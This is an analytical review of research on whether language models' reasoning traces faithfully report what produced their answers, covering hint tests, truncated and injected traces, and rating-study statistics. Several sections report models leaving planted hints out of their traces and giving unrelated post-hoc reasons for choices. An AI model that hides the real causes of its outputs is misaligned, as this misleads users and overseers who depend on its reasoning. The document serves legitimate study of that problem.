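A trace can agree with every fact in the question and still misreport what produced the answer. People use the word "faithful" for both kinds of agreement, and it can suggest four different things about a trace:

- It agrees with the facts supplied.
- It has no missing steps.
- It is logically valid, meaning that each step follows from the ones before it and the answer follows from the last.
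- It is causally faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the model's answer.

The question about Stine Bosse's employers shows that a trace can have some of these properties without the others. A trace might give the right dates for Tryg and Alka but conclude that only Tryg overlaps with TDC, which doesn't follow from those dates. Another might misdate the start of the Tryg job to 2003 and then compare the dates correctly. Its logic is valid, and if the model really did work from the wrong date, the trace is also causally faithful. If someone adds "I think it's Tryg and Alka" to the question, the model might adopt that answer and then write out a flawless comparison of dates. That trace has the first three properties but isn't causally faithful.

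The two faithfulness statements in Bhambri and colleagues' questionnaire concern the facts and the gaps. Neither covers causal faithfulness, which is what most researchers who study reasoning traces mean by faithfulness.

### Convincing and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Their example is a program trained on explanations written by people, which then explains another model's decisions. The program learns what a good explanation sounds like, but its training doesn't guarantee that its explanations match how the other model made those decisions.

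They consider the confusion dangerous. A judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and take the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason for doubt. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

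Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers not to use human judgments of an explanation's quality to evaluate faithfulness. People cannot judge faithfulness, they argue, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary." People can report only whether they find the explanation convincing. They also advise against relying on correct answers supplied by people. A faithful explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and evaluators who know the correct answer may reward the reasoning they would have used themselves. As a measure of causal faithfulness, the rating study would go against both recommendations, because it collected people's opinions, and only about traces that ended in the correct answer.

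Replacing the opinions with a test of users' performance would not solve the problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

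Many experiments on causal faithfulness still need a human reader to decide whether a trace mentions a particular influence. The reader judges only what the text contains, and the experimenter has separate evidence of what influenced the answer.

### Why reading is not enough

The case against judging causal faithfulness from the text rests on three premises:

1. A reader has the question, the facts, the answer and the trace, but cannot observe the computation that produced the answer.
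2. Two different processes can produce the same text.
3. That text can be a true account of one process and a false account of the other.

If all three hold, a reader sees the same text in both cases and has no basis for rating the two traces differently, even though only one is causally faithful. More care or subject expertise would not help, because the difference is not in the text.

Bhambri and colleagues provide a real example of the second premise. One of their questions asks where Morus Hasratyan worked while also working for Haigazian University. The rule-built trace classifies the relation as "during" and quotes the fact that Hasratyan worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A program assembled the trace from the dataset's labels, which already identified the relevant fact. After training on such traces, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced the same two sentences when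 given only the question and the list of facts. The second sentence begins "I need to use the following facts to answer the question", which might be true of the model but is not true of the program, because the program never had to work out the answer.

The rule-built traces came from a template, so they did not report any model's reasoning. Their top ratings for faithfulness can therefore only concern the text and the facts.

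A text cannot settle whether a trace is causally faithful, but it could still be evidence. Faithful and unfaithful traces may rarely have identical texts, and readers might pick up on signs that usually go with faithfulness, much as a doctor can suspect an illness from a patient's appearance. Someone would first have to establish which signs are reliable, though, by measuring causal faithfulness in some other way. Du and colleagues' critics, for instance, learned from measurements of each step's effect, which lay users do not have. A template or an editor can also supply the features that lay users seem to reward, such as brevity and order.

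Du and colleagues cite research from 2025 which found that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to perform the task. Whether it needs the reasoning depends on the model and the question. Some of the most useful evidence of faithfulness may therefore lie outside the trace's prose, since a model could write a polished or a rambling trace even if it would have given the same answer without one.

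Another objection is that Bhambri and colleagues never claimed to measure causal faithfulness in the rating study. In the August 2025 paper, they describe the property as "faithfulness to context (alignment with given facts)". This is a good defence of the statement about consistency with the facts, because readers had the facts in front of them and could check the trace against them. The description fits the questionnaire's other statement less well, because a trace can align with every fact it mentions and still skip a step.

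The defence works only if "faithfulness" keeps the qualification "to context". Elsewhere in the paper the word appears without it, including in a discussion of research on traces as explanations of how a model reached its answer. The instructions also told participants that the text explained how the model had arrived at its answer. Someone who reads, without the qualification, that participants found rule-built traces the most faithful could easily take this to be about the model's process.

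### Planting a hint

Tests of causal faithfulness change something that could affect the answer and observe what happens. In a planted-hint test, the experimenter asks a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B only when the hint is there, the hint probably caused the switch. The experimenter then checks whether the trace mentions it:

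share disclosed = switched answers whose trace mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 by showing that models' answers could follow a bias in the prompt that didn't appear in their reasoning. Anthropic later tested models trained to write long reasoning traces. According to tianpan.co (2026), when a hint was behind the answer, it appeared in the trace 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Claude's rate was about 44% lower, in relative terms, on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones.

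That drop may still be consistent with the finding that traces are more faithful when the model needs them, because a hint can remove the need. A model that can't easily solve a hard question can adopt the suggested answer, and the working in its trace may then have little to do with why it chose that answer.

The hint results don't support Tianpan.co's conclusion that a trace is a plausible monologue that the model generates in parallel with its actual computation. A trace that leaves out the hint is incomplete, but the steps it does include could still have affected the answer. The test is also limited to one influence that the experimenter already knows about. A model that always mentioned expert opinions might still leave out other influences, such as the order of the options. A trace can also mention the hint while the rest of its reasoning has no effect on the answer, which is why Du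 and colleagues measured the effect of individual steps in their own test with an expert's opinion.

### Cutting a trace short or changing it

Other tests alter the trace rather than the question. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces off partway, or inserted a mistake, and checked whether the final answer changed. If a model gives the same answer with only the first tenth of its trace as with all of it, the rest probably had little effect. They found that models sometimes answered without relying on the trace, and Du and colleagues note that the evidence of unfaithfulness was stronger for larger models.

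If the experimenter makes the model answer immediately after the cut, the result shows what it would have answered with that much reasoning. Du and colleagues instead let the model continue its reasoning from the cut. They found that with the long "thinking" mode of a small Qwen3 model switched on, 61% of responses were likely to end in the right answer from the first step, compared with 24% with it off. They interpret this as a sign that more of the problems were effectively solved before the response began. However, each continuation still included fresh reasoning, so the model could depend on its reasoning even if nearly any version of it leads to the right answer.

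Problem difficulty makes a clearer difference. In Du and colleagues' data from models with thinking mode off, almost every response to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer. Responses to easier problems, such as school arithmetic, contained such a step less often. The trace may therefore matter least on the easy questions that many experiments with human readers use.

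The result of changing a trace can also be hard to interpret. An experimenter could let R1 begin its reasoning about Bosse, change the start of the Tryg job in the trace from 2002 to 2007, and let R1 continue. If the answer no longer includes Tryg, the date in the trace influenced it. If the answer still includes Tryg, R1 may have ignored the trace, or it may have looked back at the list of facts and corrected the date without writing that down. The answer alone doesn't show which happened. In the second case, the trace was part of the model's process but left out the correction.

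### Injecting a thought

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) added new thoughts to traces. They wrote 50 requests for lists of five, each with one item that almost always appears in the answer, such as Albert Einstein in a list of the greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then began the model's reasoning with a sentence instructing it to avoid that item and giving a reason. The extreme reason for avoiding Einstein was that he was human and the writer hated humans, and the plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The model continued from that sentence as if it had written it.

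The experiment produced 45,000 lists from three models: 15,000 without an injected thought, 15,000 with an extreme one and 15,000 with a plausible one. Hao and colleagues also asked the models why they had left the item out. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the injected reason and presented it as the model's own. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Result | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
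|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the expected item, no injection | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Lists with the expected item, extreme thought | 26.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lists with the expected item, plausible thought | 43.6 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Replies that disclosed the extreme thought | 5.1 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| Replies that disclosed the plausible thought | 35.3 | 70.9 | 14.2 |

The injected thoughts lowered the share of lists with the expected item by 56 to 93 percentage points, so the content of a trace can strongly affect the answer. This is good evidence against the idea that a trace merely accompanies the answer without affecting it. It does not show that the sentences models normally write have effects this large, since few of them are direct orders to leave something out.

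Averaged over the three models, about 8% of replies to the follow-up question disclosed the extreme thought and 40% the plausible one. Other replies gave unrelated reasons, for example that the list had focused on a diversity of fields. In this experiment, the raw trace contained the cause of the omission in its opening lines, but the later explanation usually left it out and would have misled a user who saw nothing else. Lay users in the rating study preferred post-hoc explanations to raw traces on both faithfulness statements.

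The disclosure rates are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, each injected thought combined an order with a reason, and the experiment did not separate their effects. If the model left Einstein out because of the order, a reply that didn't mention hatred of humans may have omitted something that had no effect. Second, it is unclear which lists the follow-up question covered. Hao and colleagues say they asked it only about lists that left the item out, but they report replies for all 30,000 lists with an injected thought. With the plausible thought, R1 still included the item in 43.6% of lists, so it had no omission to explain in those cases. If those lists are in the total, R1's disclosure rate among actual omissions could be as high as 63%, rather than 35%. The same correction would raise its rate for the extreme thought only to about 7%.

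These results vary so much by model and by type of influence that simply calling an explanation faithful or unfaithful has little use. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued in 2020 that any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined researcher will always find a case where the two differ. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or type of input, and whether that is enough for its purpose. The questionnaire's rating scale also has degrees, but they measure how strongly users agree with a statement, not how faithful the explanation is.

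### Training on wrong reasoning

Logical validity is easier to check than causal faithfulness because it depends only on the question and the text, but the check is still difficult to automate when the text is ordinary prose. Bhambri and colleagues therefore used traces built from rules, which a program can check against the dataset's labels, to test whether correct traces go with correct answers. Matching the labels is a weaker standard than logical validity.

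They trained one copy of each small model on correct traces and another on deliberately wrong ones, which named the wrong relation and quoted the wrong facts. Both sets of training examples ended in the right answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers on new questions from three datasets: CoTempQA (the career questions), MARCO (questions people typed into Bing) and bAbI (simple reading and reasoning exercises).

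| Model and dataset | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTempQA | 52.88 | 63.88 | 60.33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, CoTempQA | 39.55 | 45.58 | 44.65 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 26.3 | 20.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MARCO | 33.7 | 28.9 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 94.41 | 95.21 | 97.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, bAbI | 94.41 | 86.17 | 96.5 |

On the career questions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 11 points higher after training on wrong traces than on correct ones. But correct traces led to better results for both models on MARCO and for Llama on bAbI. The results show that a model can learn to answer well from wrong reasoning, but they don't show that wrong reasoning is generally better for training.

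A model trained on correct traces may learn to rely on what it has just written, which could explain the results on the career questions. Qwen3-1.7B named the right relation in only 47% of its traces and retrieved the right facts in 79%, so relying on them would often produce wrong answers. A model trained on wrong traces would learn not to rely on its trace and would use the list of facts instead. If so, the less accurate model has the more causally faithful traces, because its answers depend on them. Bhambri and colleagues did not test this explanation, but cutting or changing both models' traces would test it.

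The abstract of the ACL version also reports that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test problems. On their project page, Bhambri and colleagues restate this as correct traces leading to correct answers "only 28% of the time". The two statements sound alike but have different denominators, and the 2025 version of the paper contains enough detail to tell which is right. For Qwen3-1.7B trained on correct traces, 42.76% of correct traces on the career questions came before a wrong answer, so about 57% came before a right one. Combining the published rates gives the following approximate results for every 100 questions:

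| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace | 28 | 21 | 49 |
| Incorrect trace | 25 | 26 | 51 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

The 28% is therefore the share of all test questions with both a correct trace and a right answer. The model was right 28 times out of 49 (about 57%) after a correct trace and 25 times out of 51 (about 49%) after an incorrect one, so a correct trace made a right answer only somewhat more likely. Bhambri and colleagues describe trace correctness and answer correctness as statistically independent, but they tested this only for the models trained on incorrect traces.

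The standard for a correct trace also weakens the link, because a trace had to both name the right relation and retrieve the right facts. In the Hasratyan example, Qwen3-1.7B retrieved the right fact but called the relation "equal" instead of "during". That trace counts as incorrect, although the fact alone is enough to find the answer.

The same mismatch appears when people judge ordinary reasoning. For *ReTraceQA*, a benchmark of commonsense questions, experts annotated the traces of small language models and found that the models gave the right answer after flawed reasoning in 14–24% of instances.

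### Right answers from invalid steps

Mathematics allows a stricter check. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses computer-generated word problems in the style of grade-school arithmetic. The generator records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check a whole trace. Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind the ratings, also co-wrote this paper.

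In one problem, the task is to find the total number of organs in a salt marsh. Each manatee has 18 ilea, the marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. A valid trace finds that there are 21 manatees with 21 glands each, adds glands and ilea to get the organs per manatee, and multiplies by the number of manatees. (The arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 is 16 and the answer is 14.) The checker rejects a trace that adds the number of manatees to the ilea instead of the number of glands, because it uses the wrong quantity, even though both are 21 and the answer is the same.

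Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level, including levels harder than any in its training.

| Operations in the problem | Right answers (%) | Right answers with an invalid trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 7.5 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 31.6 |

The model's training data contained no invalid traces, yet nearly a third of its right answers to the hardest problems came with one. Of those 750 invalid traces, 366 had faults that could be detected without the problem, mostly text that the checker could not parse. The other 384 were well formed and had correct arithmetic, but nearly all of them used the wrong quantity at some step, which a person would notice only by comparing the trace with the problem. Judging the questionnaire's statement about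 consistency with the facts requires this comparison, but a reader can agree with the statement without comparing the two.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. In one version, they shuffled the tokens in the first 10% of the sentences. The resulting model wrote jumbled text before each solution, so none of its traces passed the check. It still got 60.1% of the hardest problems right, slightly more than the model trained on intact traces, probably in large part because most of each trace was still readable. With 30% of the sentences jumbled, accuracy on 15-operation problems fell to 74.9%, still far above the 24.7% of a model that wrote no trace. A trace can evidently help a model reach the answer even when a person can't read part of it.

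Another model trained on traces that belonged to different problems, and the traces it wrote seem to have been useless as well as invalid. It answered 82% of problems correctly within the range of its training, compared with 88% for the model that wrote no trace. Most of its correct answers were on short problems that apparently need no written working.

Puduppully and colleagues state that they did not measure causal faithfulness, and the manatee problem shows why an invalid trace can't be assumed to be unfaithful. If the model added the manatees to the ilea, its trace contains a mistake but accurately describes what the model did. If it used the glands but wrote down the manatees, the same trace also misdescribes the process. The text would be identical in both cases, including the final answer of 14.

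## Whether four ratings measure four things

In the four-rating study, readers of raw R1 traces gave every statement almost the same average rating, from 3.31 to 3.48 on a five-point scale. That span of 0.17 points compares with 0.03 for post-hoc explanations and about 0.3 for summaries and rule-built traces. Ratings differed far more between types of text. Rule-built traces averaged 1.10 to 1.55 points higher than raw traces, depending on the statement. By this report's calculation, the type of text accounts for about 97% of the variation among the 24 averages in the published table.

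The text a group read therefore predicts its ratings quite well, whichever property a statement was about. A single question, such as "How good was this reasoning?", might have produced much the same result. But the averages hide how individuals answered, so they don't prove that readers saw only one property. If half of a group gave 5 for comprehensibility and 2 for faithfulness, and the other half did the reverse, both averages would be 3.5.

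### Reliability and discriminant validity

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. For questionnaires, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly. With k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Alpha is near 0 when items are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together. If the items vary equally and their average correlation is r, the formula becomes kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With a correlation of 0.5, two items have an alpha of 0.67 and six have an alpha of 0.86, so a longer questionnaire has a higher alpha even if its items are no more closely related.

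What alpha measures depends on what counts as an item. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated how well they understood AI explanations in seven scenarios, and alpha across the scenarios was 0.81. People who felt they understood the explanation in one scenario tended to feel the same about the others. But the average correlation between scenarios was only about 0.37, and part of it could come from some people's habit of giving high marks. Alpha for their trust ratings was 0.84. Neither alpha measures whether the participants distinguished understanding from trust.

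Whether the four ratings measure four different things is a question of discriminant validity, meaning evidence that two measures meant to capture different things do in fact differ. If a weather station had two good thermometers and one was labeled "humidity", its readings would be very consistent, but none of them would measure humidity.

One common check is the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, which compares correlations across properties with correlations within them:

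ratio = average correlation between items for different properties ÷ typical correlation between items for the same property

Suppose the two comprehensibility statements correlate at 0.8, the two faithfulness statements at 0.7, and the four pairs that mix the properties at 0.72 on average. The ratio is then about 0.96, well above the usual limits of 0.85 or 0.9, so the two properties would be nearly indistinguishable. The check needs at least two items for each property. Bhambri and colleagues used only one statement each for predictability and interpretability, so those two could not be checked even with the full data. A longer questionnaire avoids this problem. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people on Prolific compared two kinds of explanation for why a product review was or wasn't fake. They rated six qualities, such as understandability, trust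 and persuasiveness, using two or three items for each and thirteen in total.

Some researchers use "discriminant validity" to mean a questionnaire's ability to tell good explanations from bad ones. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) claims it because total scores averaged 71 in one group and 58 in the other. The four-rating questionnaire also does well by this definition, since it clearly separates raw traces from the other texts, but a single question about overall quality could do the same.

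### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency for a general impression to influence ratings of specific qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men for intelligence, physique and character were suspiciously alike. A reader put off by a trace that begins "Hmm" and keeps changing direction might likewise mark it down on everything, including its agreement with the facts. The form gave readers little reason to separate the properties, because it presented the same six statements after every question.

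Similar ratings can also be accurate. A trace that doubles back is harder to predict and follow, and a reader who can't follow it may well be unable to see why the model answered as it did. Correlations alone cannot distinguish a halo effect from properties that really occur together.

In some studies, ratings of different qualities are only moderately correlated. For *CLIN* (2026), people rated 200 short Persian literary texts on six qualities. Originality and creativity correlated at 0.58, and fluency and elaboration at 0.48. The paper calls the qualities related but not interchangeable, and adds that the correlations don't prove the qualities are distinct.

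Ratings with different names can measure the same property. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, 165 papers on computer-generated text used 204 dimensions of quality, but these reduced to 71 distinct criteria.

### What would show that the ratings differ

The first step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of statements separately for each kind of text. Pooling all 100 participants would be misleading, because differences between the groups can create a correlation that doesn't exist within them. Raw traces have low averages for both following the steps and agreement with the facts, while rule-built traces have high averages for both. Even if the two ratings were unrelated within each group, pooling these two groups would produce a correlation of about 0.45, assuming a plausible standard deviation of 0.8 in each group.

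Groups of 25 are also small for estimating correlations. A correlation of 0.5 among 25 people has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.75, so the true correlation could be weak or strong. Each person's five ratings of each statement would help somewhat, but they are not independent.

Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many items. If one factor explains nearly all of them, the questionnaire probably measures one thing. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, used it on 1,440 participants' ratings of how well they understood the kinds of information a model uses, such as a loan applicant's income. The researchers had planned three groups of items, called Understanding, Measurement and Faithfulness, but presented the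 items ungrouped so that the structure could emerge from the answers.

The versions of the scale for numerical information and for categories both produced two factors instead of three. In a follow-up analysis, this structure fitted the answers well. Rossberg and colleagues had interviewed experts, held focus groups with lay people and run a pilot study before collecting the main data, but the categories they had in mind still did not quite match the ones in people's answers. The four-rating questionnaire is too short for a similar analysis, because six statements cannot support four factors when two of the factors would have a single statement each.

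The most convincing evidence would come from changing one property of a trace at a time. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that grade texts on several dimensions. It tests whether a grader is less accurate on texts whose true score on one dimension differs from their other scores than on texts whose true scores are all similar. Relying on an overall impression gives accurate scores when a text is equally good on every dimension, but not when it is, say, fluent but wrong.

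For human readers, an experimenter could start with a plain trace that compares the dates of Stine Bosse's jobs and names Tryg and Alka. Different groups would then read versions with a single change:

| Change to the trace | Rating that should fall | Rating that should stay about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Misdate the start of the Tryg job to 2003 | Agreement with the facts | Following each step |
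| Remove the comparison of dates | No major gaps | Agreement with the facts |
| Jumble the order of the sentences | Anticipating the next steps | Agreement with the facts |
| Replace everyday words with technical ones | Understanding the reasoning | No major gaps |

If every change lowered all six ratings equally, the most likely explanation would be a halo effect, in which a reader's overall impression shapes every rating. If no change affected any rating, the readers probably weren't checking the reasoning.

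Interpretability is the hardest property to change alone, because removing the reason for an answer also leaves a gap in the trace. The deliberately wrong traces that Bhambri and colleagues wrote for training come close to changing only interpretability. The one for Gilbert Collard says that he belonged to the Socialist Party from 1969 to 1992. That sentence is as easy to read as the correct one, but it can't explain why he was general secretary decades later. Interpretability ratings should therefore fall much further than ratings of how easy each step is to follow. A fifth group of 25, which only the introduction to the 2025 paper mentions, may have read these traces.

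People can tell some properties of a text apart when the task requires it. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026) altered an AI assistant's responses to make them more or less agreeable, or more or less extraverted. In a check, 74 people saw two responses and chose the one that better matched a given trait. They distinguished the two kinds of alteration well above chance. Agreeableness may be easier to recognize than faithfulness is to verify, but a study of reasoning traces could easily add a forced choice of this kind.

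### The exceptions in the table

The summaries depart most clearly from the pattern of uniform ratings. They scored 4.24 for agreement with the facts and between 4.45 and 4.55 on every other statement. Agreement with the facts is also the only statement on which they scored below the post-hoc explanations. Readers may have noticed that the summary about Collard misstates when he joined Reconquête. If that one text caused the whole difference, its rating for agreement with the facts must have been about 1.4 points lower than the others, which is possible.

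But the explanations contain the same mistake about Collard, and their rating for agreement with the facts was 4.29, almost the same as their other ratings. More seriously, the explanation about Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau rules out one of the two offices that the answer above it presumably named. If readers had rated that explanation 2 for agreement with the facts and the other four 4.29, the average would have been 3.83. Either most readers missed the conflict, or they didn't consider it a matter of agreement with the facts.

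The ratings of raw traces show a fainter pattern. The first three statements on the form, about predictability and comprehensibility, scored 3.46 to 3.48. The last three, about interpretability and faithfulness, scored 3.31 to 3.34. This gap might reflect a real distinction between following the text and accepting it as an explanation. It might also come from the order of the statements, if readers grew less generous as they went down the page, or from chance, since there were only about 25 readers.

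Ratings near the top of the scale can hide differences between properties. A statement with an average of 4.84 can have at most 16% of its ratings below 5, so most readers of rule-built traces gave the top mark and could not go higher for a property they found even better. This ceiling cannot explain the uniform ratings of raw traces, which were in the middle of the scale.

Length and style could explain why raw traces received low ratings on every measure. A tedious text may irritate readers enough to lower all their ratings, and a hesitant tone may make even correct statements seem doubtful. A study could estimate how much each contributes by cutting the raw traces to the length of the summaries without changing their tone, or by removing the hesitations without changing the length.

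### Eight evaluators and a second set of ratings

*R2IF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reused the four properties to evaluate models that call software tools. The model has to turn a request, such as a question about the weather in San Francisco, into a command with the right settings, and it writes out its reasoning first. In a poor trace, the model might choose the right weather tool but leave out "CA" because it overlooks the tool's requirement that locations include the state.

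The human evaluation compared four versions of the small model Llama-3.2-3B. The first was the original model, the second was trained with a reward for exactly correct commands ("binary reward"), and the third was trained with an existing method called ToolRL. The fourth, R2IF, was also rewarded for reasoning that helped produce the command and explained its settings. Eight evaluators each assessed five tasks. The table shows their average ratings, with the span of each row added.

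| Version of the model | Predictability | Comprehensibility | Interpretability | Faithfulness | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.825 | 3.15 | 2.875 | 2.775 | 0.375 |
| Binary reward | 2.45 | 2.725 | 2.575 | 2.275 | 0.45 |
| ToolRL | 2.875 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.65 | 0.65 |
| R2IF | 4.85 | 4.825 | 4.8 | 4.775 | 0.075 |

R2IF led by at least 1.5 points on every property. Its four ratings hardly differ, probably because they are so close to the maximum. In each of the other three rows, comprehensibility is rated highest and faithfulness lowest. That makes sense for reasoning that is easy to read but omits something the command needs, as in the San Francisco example. This pattern is the best sign in either study that people can rate these properties differently.

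The sign is weak. The same eight people probably rated all four models, in which case the three rows are not independent, and two or three evaluators with strict ideas about faithfulness could have produced the pattern in all three. The raters may also not have been lay users, since Cheng and colleagues describe them only as evaluators.

The paper reports a Cronbach's alpha above 0.7 for every property but does not state what the items were. All 16 averages are multiples of 1/40, as they would be if eight people gave one rating per property on each of five tasks. If comprehensibility and faithfulness had each been rated on two statements, as in the original questionnaire, some of those averages would probably have been odd multiples of 1/80. So alpha does not seem to measure agreement between statements. The items could have been the five tasks, in which case alpha shows that ratings were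 consistent across tasks, or the eight evaluators, in which case it shows that they agreed with each other.

In either case, the large gap between R2IF and the rest could have produced the result. Suppose the evaluators agreed only on each model's average predictability, and everything else in their ratings was random, with a standard deviation of one point. Alpha calculated across all four models would then be about 0.81 with tasks as items and 0.88 with evaluators as items. The paper gives alpha for each property separately, so alpha is not evidence about whether the four properties differ.

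This evaluation shows that longer reasoning can earn higher ratings. On a standard set of test questions, R2IF's reasoning averaged 163 tokens, compared with 92 to 119 for the three models it beat. All of these are much shorter than a raw R1 trace, so readers may welcome more detail only up to a point.

### Readers who could check the explanation

Ratings came closer to tracking separate properties in an experiment about the health of imaginary aliens. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) invented the aliens so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each participant saw an alien's measurements, such as its glow and antenna length, and an explanation from an "alien researcher" that gave a number for each measurement's influence. Depending on the task, participants diagnosed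 the alien, judged whether a change in one measurement would raise its risk score, or decided whether a doctor had illegally used the alien's glow.

The explanations varied in three properties. A faithful explanation matched the hidden rule behind the decisions as closely as possible. A sparse one gave most measurements an influence of zero. A robust one stayed the same or nearly the same from one alien to the next. Some explanations were both sparse and robust. Each participant saw only one type.

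The researchers used formulas to measure the properties and adjusted some explanations to keep the comparison fair. For instance, under one hidden rule the sparse explanations were also perfectly faithful, so the researchers gave the faithful ones extra non-zero numbers that left their overall accuracy unchanged. In the task about the doctor, predictions from the faithful explanations differed from the real diagnosis about 5% of the time, compared with 41–45% for the other types.

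At the end, participants rated statements about the explanations from −3 to 3. One statement, that the researcher's information "does not change much", measured robustness. Each property scored highest among people whose explanations had it, with one exception. Even here there was some halo effect, because faithful explanations also got high ratings for sparsity despite containing more non-zero numbers. The sparsity statement was about narrowing down the measurements to look at, and Nofshin and colleagues suggest that participants took it as a question about general usefulness.

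These participants had several advantages over readers of reasoning traces. They began with 10 cases that included the correct decisions, so they could check what the explanation implied against them. One participant doubted the researcher because "it seems to think Glow was 0 even in the non-compliant examples". Participants then used the explanations to make 30 decisions of their own. Seeing 40 cases makes it easy to notice whether an explanation ever changes. The analysis also included only the 156 of 287 recruits who had passed questions checking that they understood the numbers.

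Readers in the four-rating study saw five traces, all leading to correct answers, and did not use them to make decisions. They could check a trace against the list of facts, but not against the model's behavior on another question. Some properties are also easier to observe than others. Anyone can count zeros or see that two explanations are identical, but finding a missing step in a long trace takes work. The alien experiment shows that people can rate properties separately when they have a way to observe each one, but it had only about ten people for each explanation type in each task, too few to show how finely they can distinguish the properties.

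### Checking the published figures

The following checks are this reference's own arithmetic on the figures that Bhambri and colleagues published.

Both versions of the paper call the ratings medians, but the table contains figures such as 4.82 and 3.31, which can't be ordinary medians. The median of a set of whole numbers is a whole number or ends in .5. Averaging each person's five ratings first wouldn't produce these figures either, because the median of 25 such averages would be a multiple of 0.2. Some software reports an interpolated median, which can take other decimal values, but the workload figures look like plain averages.

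The stated group size of 25 seems to be approximate. Each person answered each workload question once, so an average for 25 people must be a multiple of 0.04. The raw traces' averages of 4.65, 4.54 and 4.58 are not, but they fit 26 people, whose totals would be 121, 118 and 119. The summaries' averages fit 23 people and the explanations' fit 24, and no other group size from 20 to 30 fits either set. For rule-built traces, no single size below 36 fits all three averages, so perhaps some people skipped a question or the table contains an error. None of this changes the overall findings.

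The significance tests have more serious problems. A Mann–Whitney U is easier to understand when divided by the number of possible pairs of readers. For interpretability, the comparison of raw and rule-built traces gave a U of 161 out of 625, or 0.26. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the raw trace would have the higher rating about 26% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected if the groups did not differ.

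Running seven independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 30%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0071 for seven. The p-value for the difference in frustration between raw and rule-built traces is 0.01287, which would pass a correction for three tests but not for seven, or for all 21 in the appendix. The paper doesn't specify how many tests the correction covered, or whether the published p-values already include it.

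The 2025 paper gives the U for that comparison as 176.5 in the text and 102.5 in the appendix. The text also gives 176.5 for predictability, so someone may have copied it to the wrong place. Only 102.5 fits the average frustration ratings, but with 25 people in each group it would give a p-value below 0.0001, not 0.01287. The U for the comprehensibility of raw traces and summaries is given as 102.2, which is impossible because U is always a multiple of one half.

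Averages on a five-point scale also limit how large U can be. Raw traces averaged 4.65 for mental demand and explanations 2.92. The explanations would win the most pairs if 48% of their readers answered 5 and the rest 1, while 35% of the raw traces' readers answered 4 and the rest 5. Each 5 for an explanation would then beat the 4s and tie with the 5s, for a score of 0.35 + 0.65/2 = 0.675 per pair. The largest possible U is 0.48 × 0.675 × 625 = 202.5, but the paper gives 264. At least five of the nine workload tests have this problem:

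| Question | Raw traces compared with | Published U | Largest U that the averages allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Rule-built traces | 194 | 138 |
| Mental demand | Summaries | 237.5 | 197 |
| Mental demand | Explanations | 264 | 202.5 |
| Effort | Summaries | 169.5 | 158.5 |
| Frustration | Summaries | 164 | 115.5 |

Either the averages or the U values in these rows must be wrong. The rows include the only two tests where raw traces did not differ significantly from another text, so this surprising result may be a mistake.

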